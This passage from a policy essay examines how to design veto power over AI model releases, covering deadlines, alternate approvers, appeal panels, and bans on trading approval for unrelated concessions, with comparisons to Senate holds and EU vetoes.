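Officials can also stretch the meaning of safety. In *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, Loesel (2026) describes how China first required internet platforms to register their algorithms and later withheld approval until AI services conformed to "core socialist values". He fears that a US government with the same power could extract concessions, first demanding protections against cyberweapons and eventually demanding that a company explain why its model contradicts federal policy. Loesel calls such expansion inevitable. One country's history cannot establish that, but China's regulators did turn a registration rule into control over what AI products may produce.

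A short list has the opposite fault, because an approver may notice a danger that nobody thought to include. Amodei admits in a footnote that some of the biggest risks Anthropic discovered were missing from its own lists. The rule could let an approver block a system over an unlisted danger, but end that block sooner unless others agreed with her.

### No linked demands, from either side

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) suggests that an agency with power over AI models should not favour or penalise a developer for reasons unrelated to a model's test results or dangerous capabilities. Inside a company, a similar rule would have to ban offers as well as demands, so that management could not reward an approver for signing.

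The ban must still allow conditions that make the release safer. An approver could refuse to sign until the filter works, but not until they get a seat on the board. Withholding approval to get more computing power for safety research is harder to classify, because the research may make the next model safer without changing this one. A strict ban would forbid this, which seems right, since the approver can ask for the computing power when the company sets its budget.

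Unspoken bargains are harder to prevent. A firm that knows its approver wants a promotion can give her one six months later without anybody mentioning the release. Colleagues may be the only people who notice, so those who report such deals need protection. Anthropic's framework would forbid retaliation against people who report concerns in good faith. An approver who only refuses to sign may not have reported anything, so Sahoo and colleagues would protect the refusal itself. They would also shield people from lawsuits over vetoes they cast in good faith.

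### Deadlines and alternates

A deadline prevents an approver from blocking something by ignoring it. Sahoo and colleagues would give their committee a 30-day deadline. According to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), Trump's executive order of June 2026 asked companies to submit models voluntarily for up to 30 days before release, a period reportedly cut from 90 days after lobbying.

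The effect of giving one approver the power to stop an AI system depends on what happens when the approver doesn't answer in time. If silence counts as approval, a firm can get its way by sending more requests than the approver can read. An approver who receives 480 requests in an eight-hour day has one minute for each. The Senate is similarly short of floor time, but that shortage helps the senator who is blocking. If silence counts as refusal, the approver can block an action without giving a reason. A better rule would keep the action on hold and pass the request to someone else.

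The alternate also makes it harder for an approver to demand concessions in return for a signature, because the firm no longer depends on one person. But if the firm can go to an alternate whenever it dislikes the answer, it can keep asking until somebody says yes. Suppose again that each approver misses half the dangers. With two alternates, a dangerous release stops only if all three people refuse, which happens one time in eight. Anthropic similarly worries that companies will seek out lenient outside evaluators, and suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign the good ones at random.

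Alternates should therefore replace an approver who is absent, overloaded or caught withholding approval to win concessions, but never one who has refused on safety grounds. Management should not decide which of these cases applies, because it wants the system released.

### An appeal that treats the two refusals differently

In the worked example, the burden of appealing should be about 10 when the approver makes an unrelated demand and more than 60 when the approver objects on safety grounds. A panel from outside the firm could hear the appeal, and would first decide only which kind of refusal it was. It could ask the same questions as for a senator's hold or an EU veto, such as whether changing the release would satisfy the approver.

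If the approver were bargaining, the panel would remove her from the case within days and send the release to a randomly chosen alternate. The panel should not itself approve the release, because an approver who asks for a bribe may also have noticed a real fault. If the objection were about safety, the block would stand until the firm fixed the problem or a large majority of the panel found no basis for the objection.

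The panel will make mistakes. If one bargainer in five passes as sincere, the average price is four-fifths of 2 plus one-fifth of 27, or 7. If the panel also takes one sincere objector in ten for a bargainer, and the alternate then misses the danger half the time, one dangerous release in 20 gets through, whereas the cheap appeal let all of them through. Paying a bargainer moves money from the firm to someone who does not deserve it, but overruling a correct objection harms people who had no part in the decision. When in doubt, the panel should therefore treat a refusal as sincere, except perhaps when the approver has asked for control over the AI system.

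Choosing the panel is the hardest part, because a company's directors have an interest in releasing its products and government officials may have other quarrels with the company, as Anthropic found. Companies also have an interest in the design. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the AI industry should police itself and notes that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow. Amodei thinks that neither companies nor governments can safely have full control of AI.

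One option in Anthropic's framework would make the agency sue before it could block a model, which would leave the decision to judges, who are more independent. In an emergency the agency could block a model temporarily, but the block would lapse unless a court upheld it. Another option would stop the agency from acting on its own risk assessment, so it would have to wait until, for instance, the developer or an independent evaluator found a serious danger. This would make political favouritism harder, but it would also leave an official who alone had seen the danger unable to act.

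Courts are slow, and motives are hard to prove there. The European Parliament's case over Hungary's money has already taken more than two and a half years. A standing panel could decide within weeks, and courts could correct its decisions later. Its members would serve fixed terms and be paid from a fund to which all developers contribute. The panel would need facts that the firm had not selected. Resident evaluators could tell it what the firm knew, and Amodei says Anthropic has already begun working with the kind that the proposed law would require.

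One person should probably be able to stop an AI system for a short time, but need the panel's agreement to keep it stopped. If the firm loses 4 from a two-week pause and an approver loses 6 by refusing, she can't gain by holding out for a concession, because the firm would give up at most 4 to avoid the pause. An approver who notices a danger still gets two weeks to show it to others. The rule would have to limit her to one pause per release unless she had new evidence. Otherwise, she and a colleague could take turns renewing the pause, as senators once did with their holds. For actions that cannot wait two weeks, the pause would have to be much shorter.

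### Approvers are not senators

Legislators answer to voters and may bargain openly on their behalf. Tuberville stated his terms on the Senate floor, and Orbán stated his on the radio. A safety officer who asked for a board seat in return for her approval would be violating her duty to her employer, and perhaps the law, so she would ask in private.

A chief executive can usually dismiss an approver, whereas the Senate majority leader cannot dismiss a senator. Approvers are therefore more likely to refuse too seldom than to demand too much. An approver also lacks the protection that Cramer got from colleagues with the same privilege. She may be the only person at the company with this power, in which case her colleagues would lose nothing if management abolished it.

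Another reason to make a safety refusal harder to overrule than a hold is that a mistaken release may do permanent damage. A company cannot get back every copy of a model that people have downloaded. The Senate, by contrast, could still confirm the officers whose promotions Tuberville had delayed and vote to give them back pay.

Government approvers resemble senators and ministers more than a company's safety officer does. They serve elected politicians who want many other things, and the companies they regulate cannot fire them. When the Trump administration wanted a share of Nvidia's sales to China, the president discussed the price with reporters. A ban on demanding unrelated concessions in return for approval would therefore matter more for an agency with the power Amodei proposes than for a company's safety officer, who is more likely to need protection from her employer.
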